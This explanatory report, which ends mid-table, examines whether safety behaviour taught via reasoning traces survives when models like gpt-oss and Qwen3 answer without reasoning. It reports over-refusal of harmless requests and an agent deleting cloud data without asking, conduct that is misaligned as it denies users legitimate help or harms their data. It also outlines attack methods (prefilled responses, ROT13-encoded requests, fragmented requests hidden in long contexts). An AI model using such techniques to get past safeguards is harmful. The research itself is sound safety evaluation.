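# Whether safety behavior taught through reasoning persists when a model answers without reasoning

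## How safety is taught through reasoning, and how the reasoning can go missing

A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Generating each token takes one run of the network, called a forward pass. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write working notes before it answers. These notes are called a reasoning trace, chain of thought or thinking, and special markers separate them from the final answer. Each token in the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can split a problem into steps, keep intermediate results as text, and correct earlier mistakes. A direct answer has no trace before it, so the model must determine what kind of reply to give while it processes the request.

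Reasoning models first became known for mathematics and programming. In late 2024 OpenAI applied the same ability to safety by training models to recall written rules and reason about them before replying. But operators often run reasoning models with a short reasoning trace or none, since each extra token adds delay and cost, and developers train cheaper models to copy the behavior of reasoning models while answering immediately. Most of the evidence on how much of the safety behavior persists in those settings concerns only whether models refuse harmful requests.

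### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI's announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), introduced the method and attributed the failures of earlier models to two weaknesses in their safety training. First, models that must respond instantly lack the time to work through complex and borderline cases. The accompanying paper, *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), describes this limit as a fixed amount of compute per request, regardless of difficulty. Second, models had to infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate outputs and training favors the higher-rated ones. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model does much of the rating. In both methods, a written specification helps produce the ratings, but the model being trained never receives the text.

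Deliberative alignment gives it the text, and then takes it away again:

1. OpenAI starts from a reasoning model that it has trained only to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. Engineers collect prompts and sort them by safety category. For each prompt they place the matching part of the safety specification in the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes a user's message. With the rules in view, the model writes a trace that refers to them, and then an answer.
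3. A second language model acts as judge. It has the specification too, and it scores the results so that engineers can discard the poor ones.
4. Engineers delete the specification from every surviving record. A record now holds a request, a trace that cites rules, and an answer.
5. The model goes through supervised fine-tuning on these records, which means that it learns to imitate them. Since the rules no longer stand in the prompt, it can reproduce them only from its own weights.
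6. Reinforcement learning follows. The model responds to further prompts, the judge scores the responses against the specification, and training strengthens whatever scored well.

Deleting the specification in step 4 trains the model to apply the rules without having them in the prompt. A developer could instead keep the whole specification in every prompt, but Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that this lengthens prompts and slows answers, and that the model may still miss the rule that applies.

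Step 6 has a restriction that affects how far the trace can be trusted. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* explains that OpenAI selects among traces only for the fine-tuning stage and avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. The post compares selecting traces during reinforcement learning to a history teacher grading pupils' reflections on how they did their homework. The pupils learned to write reflections that would please the teacher and kept using Wikipedia.

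OpenAI's published sample shows the trained behavior at its best. A user sends a request in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its trace, o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decodes the text letter by letter and finds a question about using untraceable payments for a pornographic website to keep the police away. It goes through the policy on helping people break the law, notes that the encoding looks like a trick, and refuses. A model without a trace would have to work out what the request is and apply a rule to it before writing its first word.

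On benchmarks, o1 refused more jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model past its rules) than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that the system as a whole works, but little evidence about the reasoning trace in particular, because o1 differs from those models in many other ways. Slightly more direct evidence is that o1 does somewhat better with more computation at answer time, a result Zvi Mowshowitz highlights in *On Deliberative Alignment*. He also objects that the tests cover only obedience to a content policy and not deception, which worries him more. OpenAI has since applied the method to deception too. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes versions of o3 and o4-mini that learned to reason about a specification against scheming before they act.

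OpenAI also used this recipe for gpt-oss, its pair of openly downloadable reasoning models, and *STAR-1* (2025) is an open imitation. Its developers wrote policies for eight safety categories, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They matched each request with a category and its policy, which gave them 41,000 triplets. They then used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to generate traces from the triplets, and kept about 1,000 examples for training.

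No step in the procedure OpenAI describes trains the model to answer safely without reasoning first. Every fine-tuning record contains a reasoning trace, and the reinforcement stage trains the model to use its trace better. This training probably affects direct answers too, because it changes the same weights that produce them, but the procedure gives no way to predict how large the effect is.

### Three ways to lose the trace

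Some models have a setting that lets an operator turn reasoning off. In other open models, researchers can get a similar effect by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning trace before the model has written anything, so that the next token is part of the answer. Neither method changes the model's weights, so any change in behavior comes from the missing reasoning text.

The trace can also be too short. Many models offer a reasoning effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and some operators cap the number of tokens. Experimenters also truncate traces. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut traces at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of their natural length and sampled eight final answers from each resulting trace. At low effort, the model finishes a brief trace, whereas truncation can stop a trace partway through the reasoning, which in the ROT13 case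 might be after the decoding and before the policy check.

Distillation is the third route. A developer collects a teacher model's outputs and trains a student model to imitate them. If the developer keeps only the final answers and leaves out the reasoning traces, the student learns to answer at once. The effect of removing the trace is harder to isolate here because the network has changed along with the format. A student may refuse less than its teacher because it lacks the trace, because it is too small to copy the teacher well, or because it has kept unsafe behaviors from its original weights. Pathmanathan and Huang found this last problem even in students trained on full traces, which had learned to write the reasoning. Internalization is a related technique that trains a model to reach the result of its trace without writing it.

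### What could happen to the safety behavior

Training may store the rule in the weights. Fine-tuning on thousands of traces that link a kind of request to a kind of refusal might build that link directly, much as a driver who once recited the right-of-way rules now brakes without reciting them. The model would then reach the same decision without the trace, so removing it would have little effect.

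Alternatively, the safety gain may depend on the written trace. Training would have taught the model a procedure (recall the rule, compare the request, decide) that it carries out in the text, so removing the text would remove the gain. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) offers some support for this. Holding one particular trace fixed sharply reduced the variation in whether a model refused, so the content of the trace influences the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, the refusal developed gradually over the trace.

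The outcome could also depend on the request. A plain demand for bomb-making instructions resembles thousands of training examples, so a model may recognize it without reasoning. A model needs intermediate steps to decode a hidden harmful aim or piece one together from scattered parts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model refused every harmful objective that was stated plainly, but were less reliable when they had to assemble the objective from fragments. Because these were reasoning models, the result does not measure the effect of removing the reasoning trace, but it does show that a perfect score on easy requests is weak evidence of how a model will handle hard ones. Before looking at any direct test, an outcome that varies with the request seems the most plausible of the three.

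The reasoning trace sometimes makes a model less safe, a case that none of the three possibilities covers. In reasoning models with poor safety scores, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that internal signs of refusal dropped sharply in the last few tokens of the trace, and that cutting the thinking short and forcing an answer made the models refuse more often. Each model therefore has to be tested to establish whether it becomes less safe without reasoning.

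### Two error rates and a difference

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. Over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. In a typical over-refusal from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained on STAR-1 data refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

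Either rate alone is easy to game. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Training can quickly produce a model close to this. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals only. Three of them were refusing over 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two were by step 30.

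Safety calibration is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A perfect model scores 100 points, and a model that refuses everything, or nothing, scores zero. The website *RefusalBench*, which tests models on biology research prompts, uses the same formula but calls it Youden's J, its name in statistics. Nine models there refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Grok 4.20's calibration is therefore at least 92 points, and Kimi K2.6's is at most 9.

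Ri and colleagues measured both error rates before and after several kinds of safety training, on harmful prompts chosen to be difficult. They counted any compliance with a harmful prompt as a successful attack, so calibration follows from their figures by subtraction:

| Model and added training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 7.1 → 24.5 |
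| gpt-oss-20b, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 28.6 → 13.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, STAIR | 26.5% → 26.4% | 44.9% → 68.6% | 28.6 → 5.0 |

ThinkSafe trains a model on safety traces that researchers steered it into writing, and STAIR rewards structured safety reasoning. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 56 points, but over two thirds of that gain came with a matching rise in refusals of harmless requests, and calibration improved by about 17 points. STAR-1 training on gpt-oss-20b looks successful if only over-refusal is measured. STAIR training hardly changes the attack success rate, while the model loses most of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

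The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 open models by attack success rate, found that the three safest were reasoning models, including both gpt-oss models, and attributed this to their reasoning. *When Does Chain of Thought Improve Safety* (2026) found that reasoning models did better than ordinary ones, but did worse once unnecessary refusals counted against them.

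Calibration weighs both errors equally, so models that behave differently can get the same score. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and 45% of harmless ones scores 50, and so does a model that refuses 60% and 10%. Few people would deploy these two models for the same purpose, so a careful study reports both rates as well as the difference.

A response that doesn't refuse isn't always harmful. When Zbib and colleagues had people read a sample of responses, 44 replies to harmful prompts contained no effective refusal. Of those, 25 were harmful, 9 mixed a refusal with leaked content, 6 were confused or irrelevant, and 4 steered the user somewhere safe. This matters for comparisons across reasoning settings, because a model may give more confused answers without a reasoning trace, and a study that counts only refusals would classify those answers as harmful.

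Judging the reasoning trace along with the final answer can also distort such comparisons. A trace may spell out a dangerous method before the model refuses, and the judge would then mark the reasoning model down for text that has no counterpart in a direct answer. Ri and colleagues therefore labeled only the final answer, and *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) likewise discards everything before the marker that ends the thinking.

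### The four-cell test

The obvious experiment takes a safety-trained model, runs it with reasoning on and then off, and compares the refusals. That mixes up two things. The model may have behaved differently in the two modes before anyone gave it safety training, and it may have refused many harmful requests already. A clean test measures the same model before and after the training, in both modes, with the same prompts and the same judge. Here is how the four cells might look, with invented figures for the share of harmful requests refused:

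| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | 60% |
| After safety training | 95% | 78% |
| Gain | 40 points | 18 points |

Someone who saw only the "after" row would note that the model keeps 78 of its 95 points without reasoning, or 82%, and conclude that the safety training carries over well. But 60 of those 78 points were there from the start. The persistence ratio (not a standard term in the field) compares only what the training added:

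persistence ratio = gain with reasoning off ÷ gain with reasoning on

In the invented case that is 18/40, or 45%. Less than half of the improvement reaches the direct answers.

The ratio should be near 100% if training stores the rule in the weights, and near zero if the model needs the reasoning trace to behave safely. If safe behavior persists on easy prompts but not on hard ones, a single ratio is close to meaningless because it depends on how many easy prompts the test contains. Computing the ratio separately for plain and disguised requests solves this problem.

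The same calculation can give a very different result for safety calibration. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the training raises over-refusal from 5% to 10% with reasoning on and from 5% to 20% with it off. Calibration then rises from 50 to 85 points with reasoning and from 55 to 58 without it. The ratio falls from 45% to 3/35, about 9%, because most of what looked like persistent safety was a general reluctance to answer.

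The ratio is meaningless when the gain with reasoning on is close to zero, and a model that already refuses nearly everything in one mode has little room to improve there. The ratio can exceed 100%, or turn negative if the training makes direct answers worse. It is also noisier than the percentages used to calculate it. If each cell has 500 harmful prompts and the cells are treated as independent samples, the 45% in the example has a 95% margin of error of roughly 15 points either way.

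The "before" row is hard to fill because developers usually release only the finished model. Outside researchers can instead add their own safety training to an open model and test it before and after, though this measures the effect of their training rather than the developer's. For distillation, the design also has to change so that the reasoning-off column holds the student's results from before and after it learns from the teacher's answers. A low ratio then no longer shows that the missing trace is the cause. To isolate the trace's effect, a researcher has to train a second copy of the same student on the same examples with the traces included.

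## OpenAI's models with reasoning skipped or kept short

OpenAI released its two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and trained both with deliberative alignment, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A researcher with the weights controls every token the model reads, including the ones that open the reasoning trace, so they can make the model answer without reasoning. Outsiders have much less control over OpenAI's hosted models, so most of the evidence on how OpenAI's models behave when they skip the trace comes from these two.

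### Channels and effort levels

The gpt-oss models read and write conversations in a format that OpenAI calls harmony. Special tokens mark where each message begins and who wrote it, and each message from the model is labeled with a channel. The reasoning trace goes in the analysis channel, most tool calls in the commentary channel, and the reply to the user in the final channel. The model normally writes an analysis message, closes it, then opens a final message and answers.

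Operators choose among three effort levels by writing a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. OpenAI trained the models to write longer traces, on average, at higher levels. The line is an instruction rather than a token limit, so trace length still varies a lot between requests. No level turns reasoning off, but low effort can come close. In *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of socially biased answers, gpt-oss-120b's traces averaged 86 tokens at medium effort and 24 at low effort. The median at low effort was zero, so the model wrote no trace on at least half of those questions.

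A researcher can skip the trace on every request by writing the opening of the final channel into the model's input. The model seldom met this format in training, at least for requests that it would normally reason about, because the fine-tuning examples in deliberative alignment all include a trace. If safety gets worse, the cause could be the missing reasoning or the unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input is probably the smaller problem, since *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) found gpt-oss-20b robust to standard harmful prompts in its usual format and only slightly weaker when testers altered the format.

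### Refusals with the analysis channel skipped

In the main experiment, from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li and colleagues at Huawei compared 32 open models from 13 families, ranging from 3 to 235 billion parameters. They counted ten of these as able to run both with and without reasoning, including the two gpt-oss models. They made those two skip reasoning by forcing open the final channel, where the model writes its answer.

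The harmful prompts came from five datasets. AdvBench supplied 520 plainly harmful instructions, and XSTest and HarmBench supplied 200 harmful prompts each. SorryBench (9,236 prompts) and StrongREJECT (11,573) are much larger because they also present harmful requests through dozens of jailbreak techniques. A separate safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, classified each response nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They ran the prompts unmodified and then under several attacks. In the most effective attack, the attacker supplied the start of the model's response.

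When no attack was used, gpt-oss-120b stayed almost perfectly safe on AdvBench, XSTest and HarmBench even without a reasoning trace, so it doesn't need to write out its reasoning to refuse plain harmful requests.

But when the attacker supplied the start of the response, gpt-oss-120b without reasoning had attack success rates of 9.5% to 35.2% on the same three datasets. The highest rate was on AdvBench, where the attack succeeded on about 183 of the 520 prompts. With reasoning, it never succeeded on AdvBench. (Li and colleagues report the range of 9.5% to 35.2% both as the rate without reasoning and as the reduction from reasoning. The two are equal on AdvBench because the rate with reasoning was zero.) The gap on AdvBench is unusually large. Averaged over all the models and datasets, reasoning lowered the attack's success rate by only 5.8 percentage points.

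In one published example with reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b started from the attacker's words, then compared the request with OpenAI's policy, classified it as harassment and defamation, and refused. Deliberative alignment trains this procedure. Without a reasoning trace, the model must continue its answer directly from words that already point toward compliance.

Reasoning also helped both gpt-oss models resist the jailbreak prompts in SorryBench and StrongREJECT, where nobody had tampered with the response. Most of Alibaba's Qwen3 models became less safe with reasoning on the same prompts, so the benefit may depend on how a developer trains the reasoning.

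Several details of the set-up make the 35-point gap on AdvBench hard to take at face value:

- **Leftover reasoning.** Forcing the final channel open did not always stop the model from reasoning. In one example gpt-oss-20b wrote its deliberations inside the answer, noticed that the request broke policy, and refused. A true direct answer might have been less safe, so the experiment may understate the value of the trace.
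- **Scoring.** The judge counted harmful text in the trace as well as in the answer, so a response that starts badly and ends in a refusal could count as a failure. That would overstate the danger of skipping the trace. It also makes the result with reasoning more impressive, because a rate of zero means that the judge found no harmful traces either.
- **Effort.** The prompt templates set effort to low for runs without reasoning and to high for runs with it. The gap therefore compares the two extremes, and ordinary use at medium effort might fall somewhere between them.

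These problems don't much affect the finding on plain requests. Leftover reasoning could also have helped the model refuse those, but the published example comes from a run under attack, and a model has little need to reason before refusing a plain request in one sentence.

The researchers also tried the attack on GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's hosted models. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.19%, or one prompt in 520, both with and without the attack. This result is weak evidence about skipped reasoning, because the researchers sent the attack text to GPT-5.2 through the ordinary chat interface, whereas on gpt-oss they could write directly into the model's own message.

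### Where the surviving refusals come from

The experiment can't establish that deliberative alignment stored the safety rules in gpt-oss's weights and that the reasoning trace matters only under attack, because it didn't include a version of gpt-oss from before the safety training.

Suppose that gpt-oss refuses 99% of plain harmful requests both with and without reasoning. If it refused 10% in both modes before safety training, the whole gain carries over to direct answers, and the persistence ratio is 100%. But it might instead have refused 90% when it answered directly and only 10% when it reasoned, perhaps because training on mathematics and code had taught it to work toward a solution to any request. The gain would then be 9 points without reasoning and 89 with it, for a ratio of about 10%. These figures are invented, but both cases fit the published result.

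Other parts of the training could explain why the models refuse even without a reasoning trace. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially dangerous biological knowledge, out of the pretraining data, and a model that lacks this knowledge will produce fewer harmful answers whether or not it reasons. OpenAI also trained the models to follow the system prompt over the developer message, and the developer message over the user's, when these conflict. The models' knowledge runs to June 2024, by which time the web held many examples of chatbots declining to help. A model could learn to refuse obviously harmful requests from that text alone.

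Li and colleagues' ranking, which puts gpt-oss-20b first and gpt-oss-120b third, is a further reason for doubt about the effect of the reasoning. The ranking uses each model's worst result on each dataset, and the researchers ran the attacks in both modes for models that have two. The gpt-oss scores therefore appear to include runs without a reasoning trace. If so, the two models ranked near the top even with their weaker mode counted, and something other than the written trace must explain a good part of their lead.

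Some of this apparent safety may be a general tendency to refuse. The attack success rates cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show how many harmless requests gpt-oss refuses when it answers directly. That matters for gpt-oss-20b, which refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in the tests by Ri and colleagues. The experiment could also measure over-refusal with the final channel forced open, which would take little extra work.

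GPT-5.3, a newer hosted model, shows the same stability on ordinary prompts. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline requests, compared GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The share of requests declined changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in each model. The comparison again lacks a model from before safety training, and the share can stay similar even if a model declines different requests.

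The reasoning trace can affect whether the model refuses, even though the totals are stable. In a very small test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), researchers began gpt-oss's trace with an analysis that made a harmless request look incriminating, and the model refused in all seven cases.

OpenAI is better placed than anyone to fill in the missing row. Its published recipe for deliberative alignment starts from a model with no safety training, so the company probably has, or could make, such a version of gpt-oss. OpenAI also built variants of gpt-oss-120b that comply with unsafe requests, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and kept them private. Those variants would not be a good substitute, because OpenAI made them by training the finished model to comply, which may have removed refusals the model already made before its safety training.

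### When the trace is short

OpenAI (2024) presented o1's reasoning as a new way to improve safety, and in the deliberative alignment paper the model did somewhat better with more computation. In January 2025, OpenAI published a study of adversarial attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More computation made many of the attacks less successful, with important exceptions. Both experiments varied the amount of reasoning in models that always reasoned, so neither shows how a model behaves without reasoning. OpenAI has also replaced all of these models several times since.

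The clearest evidence on gpt-oss comes from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*. Its authors took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and split each into two to four fragments, none of which states the request. The model then received the fragments with a neutral instruction to describe the procedure they imply. In some runs the fragments stood alone, and in others the researchers scattered them through as many as 64,000 tokens of text from books. A response counted as unsafe only if a judge gave it the top score for fulfilling the hidden request. Expressed as attack success rates, the results by effort level are:

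| Model and surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, fragments alone | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 88% | 60% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 93% | 40% | 24% |

When the same requests appeared in full, gpt-oss-120b at its default setting complied with at most 2% of them, even in the longest texts. Reasoning effort had a much larger effect on the fragmented requests than any Li and colleagues found on plain requests, and this effect appeared with the models in their normal format and no tampering with the response.

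To fulfill a hidden request, the model has to find the fragments among 64,000 tokens and put them together. At low effort, gpt-oss-120b did this 88% of the time, so a short trace was enough for the task itself, but it failed to recognize the assembled request as one to refuse. In this setting, shortening the reasoning weakened the model's safety judgment far more than its ability to work out what someone wants.

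The traces of gpt-oss-20b support this reading. The researchers sorted its responses to the 16,000-token prompts by type of failure. At low effort, where the trace averaged 311 characters (perhaps 50 words), the model assembled the request without noticing that it was harmful in 72.7% of cases. That share fell to 21.7% at medium effort and 13.0% at high effort, where the trace averaged 3,884 characters. The share of cases in which the model gave a warning and then complied fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. Longer traces seem to help mainly by giving the model a chance to notice the harm. The researchers caution that other effects of higher effort may contribute, since they observed the traces but did not manipulate them.

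The benefit of higher effort also depends on how difficult the prompt is. With the fragments alone, raising effort from low to medium removed most of the failures, but raising it to high removed almost none. With 64,000 tokens of surrounding text, each step helped, but the model still complied more than a third of the time at high effort. An operator who finds no difference between medium and high effort on short prompts could easily conclude, wrongly, that there is none on long documents.

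The table is an imperfect measure of safety judgment for two reasons. Any response below the judge's top score counts as safe, even if it is confused or incomplete. The researchers also did not report how often gpt-oss refused harmless fragments at each effort level, so part of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to refuse everything. The two safety-trained versions of a smaller model they also tested refused 36% to 41% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

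More reasoning effort does not protect against every kind of attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that attacks on gpt-oss's reasoning-based safeguards worked about equally well at low, medium and high effort. A longer trace gives the model more chances to detect a problem, but this helps little once an attacker has corrupted the reasoning.

Outside refusals, the evidence is limited and mixed. In *BiasTrace*, gpt-oss-120b gave fewer biased answers at medium effort than at low effort, with the largest improvement on some categories such as age. In its traces, the model also acknowledged a possible bias more often (7.1% of cases, up from 1.5%). *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested restraint by asking GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to fix software bugs that did not exist. The correct response was to leave the code unchanged, which the model did in 61.5% of cases at low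 effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the trend could be noise, and changing the wording of the prompt made a bigger difference. More reasoning apparently helps little if the model has not learned that doing nothing is an acceptable answer.

### OpenAI's own results by effort level

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss gives results on mathematics, coding and general knowledge at all three effort levels, but its tables for disallowed content and jailbreaks give only one score per model. The one partial exception is HealthBench, which grades conversations about health for both quality and safety. gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 at low effort and 57.6 at high effort, and stayed at about 90 at every level on the subset of criteria that several physicians had agreed on. The same change from low to high effort raised its accuracy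 without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.4% to 92.5%. Good answers to health questions therefore appear to depend far less on long reasoning than good mathematics does. But HealthBench mixes safety with general helpfulness, and few of its conversations resemble a disguised harmful request.

The cards for GPT-5.6, a family of hosted models from summer 2026, have the same gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, introduced curves that plot performance against reasoning effort, but its table of disallowed content gives each model one score per category and doesn't state the effort level. OpenAI updated two of the models in August. For the card on those versions, *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most people use the models that way, and ran its capability tests at maximum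 effort.

Testing at the lowest setting is sensible, and it shows how a current model behaves with short reasoning. On prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family, avoided disallowed output in 99.7% of cases involving nonviolent crime, 95.9% of those involving violent crime, and only 76.5% of those involving gore. These results show that the model is fairly safe when it reasons little, but the tables contain no scores for it at higher effort, so they don't show how much safer it would be if it reasoned more.

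Comparing the July and August tables does not show whether reasoning effort affects the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 93.0% in July and 92.2% in August across the eight categories that the tables share, but the scores come from different versions of the model, the July scores have no stated effort level, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards.

The August card contains a hint that developers can improve quick answers directly. GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier ChatGPT model for fast replies, avoided disallowed sexual content involving minors in 82.9% of difficult cases when OpenAI first released it and in 99.1% after an update in May. OpenAI does not explain what it changed. If the update included safety training aimed at fast replies, good behavior at low effort in recent models is weak evidence that safety behavior taught through reasoning carries over on its own.

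In at least one case, OpenAI has assumed that extra computation leaves safety mostly unchanged. OpenAI (2026) treats the safety results of GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation running in parallel, and tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation could matter. That may be reasonable for a model that already reasons at length, but the results on hidden requests are a good reason not to assume that safety also stays mostly unchanged when long reasoning is cut to very little.

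High effort may also bring risks for AI agents, which act on a computer instead of only answering questions. In simulations of its internal coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, though the absolute rates were low. OpenAI suspects that this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest effort levels, which its staff use widely. It did not publish the same comparison at low effort, so the published results don't show whether effort contributes to the difference.

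## Qwen3 and other models with a thinking switch

The gpt-oss models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so researchers had to force them to skip it. Qwen3, a family of open models that Alibaba released in April 2025, has a thinking switch, and Alibaba trained the same weights to answer both with and without a reasoning trace. But Alibaba's account of the post-training does not indicate that Qwen3 learned safety by reasoning about rules. Results from Qwen3 therefore show how a trace affects safety behavior that was probably learned another way, and they are useful as a baseline for judging deliberative alignment.

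### How the switch works, and how Qwen3 learned to refuse

An operator can turn thinking off by adding a short flag to a message or by changing a setting in the chat template, the code that formats a conversation for the model. The setting inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's reply, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, and the model answers after it.

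The largest models learned the two modes in four stages, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba first fine-tuned them on worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science to teach them the basics of reasoning at length, then strengthened that ability with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. In the third stage, it fine-tuned them on examples, some with a reasoning trace and some with an empty thinking block. A final round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and using tools. Most of the smaller models skipped these stages and learned both modes by distillation from the two largest.

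The report describes no safety training or reasoning about a written rule in any of the four stages. The last stage comes closest, because it uses a reward model trained on human preferences to score answers to open-ended questions. People who compare answers tend to rate harmful ones lower, so training on these scores could have taught Qwen3 to refuse some requests.

The switch gives a cleaner comparison than forcing open gpt-oss's final channel, because Qwen3 was trained on many examples with the empty block. But the two modes were trained on different kinds of examples. The traces came from technical problems, while the direct answers covered a wider range, including creative writing, role-play and general questions. If the direct examples contained refusals and the traces did not, Qwen3 would refuse more with thinking off, for a reason unrelated to the reasoning text. Any gap between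 the modes may combine the effect of removing the reasoning with the effect of the different training examples.

The switch affects some abilities much more than others. The largest Qwen3 model scored 81.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition with thinking on and 24.7% with it off. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, it scored 95.6 with thinking on and 96.1 with it off. If refusing a harmful request is more like ordinary conversation than competition mathematics, the switch should make little difference to safety.

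### Thinking usually makes Qwen3 less safe

Turning thinking on made Qwen3 models more likely to give harmful responses in most cases. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four Qwen3 models in both modes on three sets of harmful requests: HEx-PHI (300 requests), HarmBench (200) and the chat-only part of AgentHarm (52). GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a rating of 3 or more counted as misaligned. The table gives the misalignment rate with thinking on, then off.

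| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% / 15.4% | 22.6% / 13.5% | 30.8% / 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% / 9.8% | 19.0% / 14.5% | 26.9% / 23.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% / 7.6% | 30.2% / 4.5% | 28.8% / 13.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% / 7.4% | 15.3% / 10.5% | 21.2% / 17.3% |

The rate was higher with thinking on in all twelve comparisons, though some of the differences come from very few requests. On HarmBench, Qwen3-32B's rate was 30.21% with thinking on and 4.52% with it off, a difference of about 50 requests out of 200. On AgentHarm, Qwen3-8B's rates differed by two requests out of 52.

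In one published example, a user asks for a tutorial on buying GameStop shares with borrowed money while ignoring the risks. Qwen3-4B refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it restated the request and started to explain how leveraged trading works. Yan and colleagues often found this pattern, in which the model reasons about how to produce what the user asked for without considering whether it should.

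The content of the reasoning traces a model learns to write seems to matter more than their length. Yan and colleagues identified several shortcuts in the traces, such as seeking support for a first idea without rechecking it. They fine-tuned eight models on two sets of mathematics solutions of similar length, which GPT-4o-mini had edited to contain these shortcuts in one set and avoid them in the other. Misalignment rose in all eight models after training on the set with shortcuts, and fell in five of the eight after training on the set without them. For Qwen3-4B, it rose by 22.2 points and fell by 5.7 points, respectively. Deliberative alignment also works by shaping the content of traces, so it's quite possible for traces to make Qwen3 less safe and gpt-oss safer.

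A more recent comparison covers smaller models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used two benchmarks of harmful requests and had a judge label each answer separately from its trace. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
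| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The gap at 8 billion parameters is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.0535). The researchers also rephrased the requests in 20 styles. Under the most effective style, the Qwen3 models complied with 98% to 99% of requests with thinking on and 93% to 95% with it off.

### Harmful thoughts before safe answers

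Some of the gap in other studies comes from judges that count a harmful trace as a failure even when the answer refuses. Li and colleagues scored responses this way in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, and their separate rates for SorryBench, without the added attacks on the prompt or response, show how much it matters:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on: harmful answer | Thinking on: harmful trace | Thinking on: either one |
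|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.92% | 9.12% | 7.58% | 12.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.79% | 11.48% | 9.45% | 15.63% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.47% | 9.25% | 9.94% | 15.43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.03% | 13.30% | 16.76% | 21.88% |

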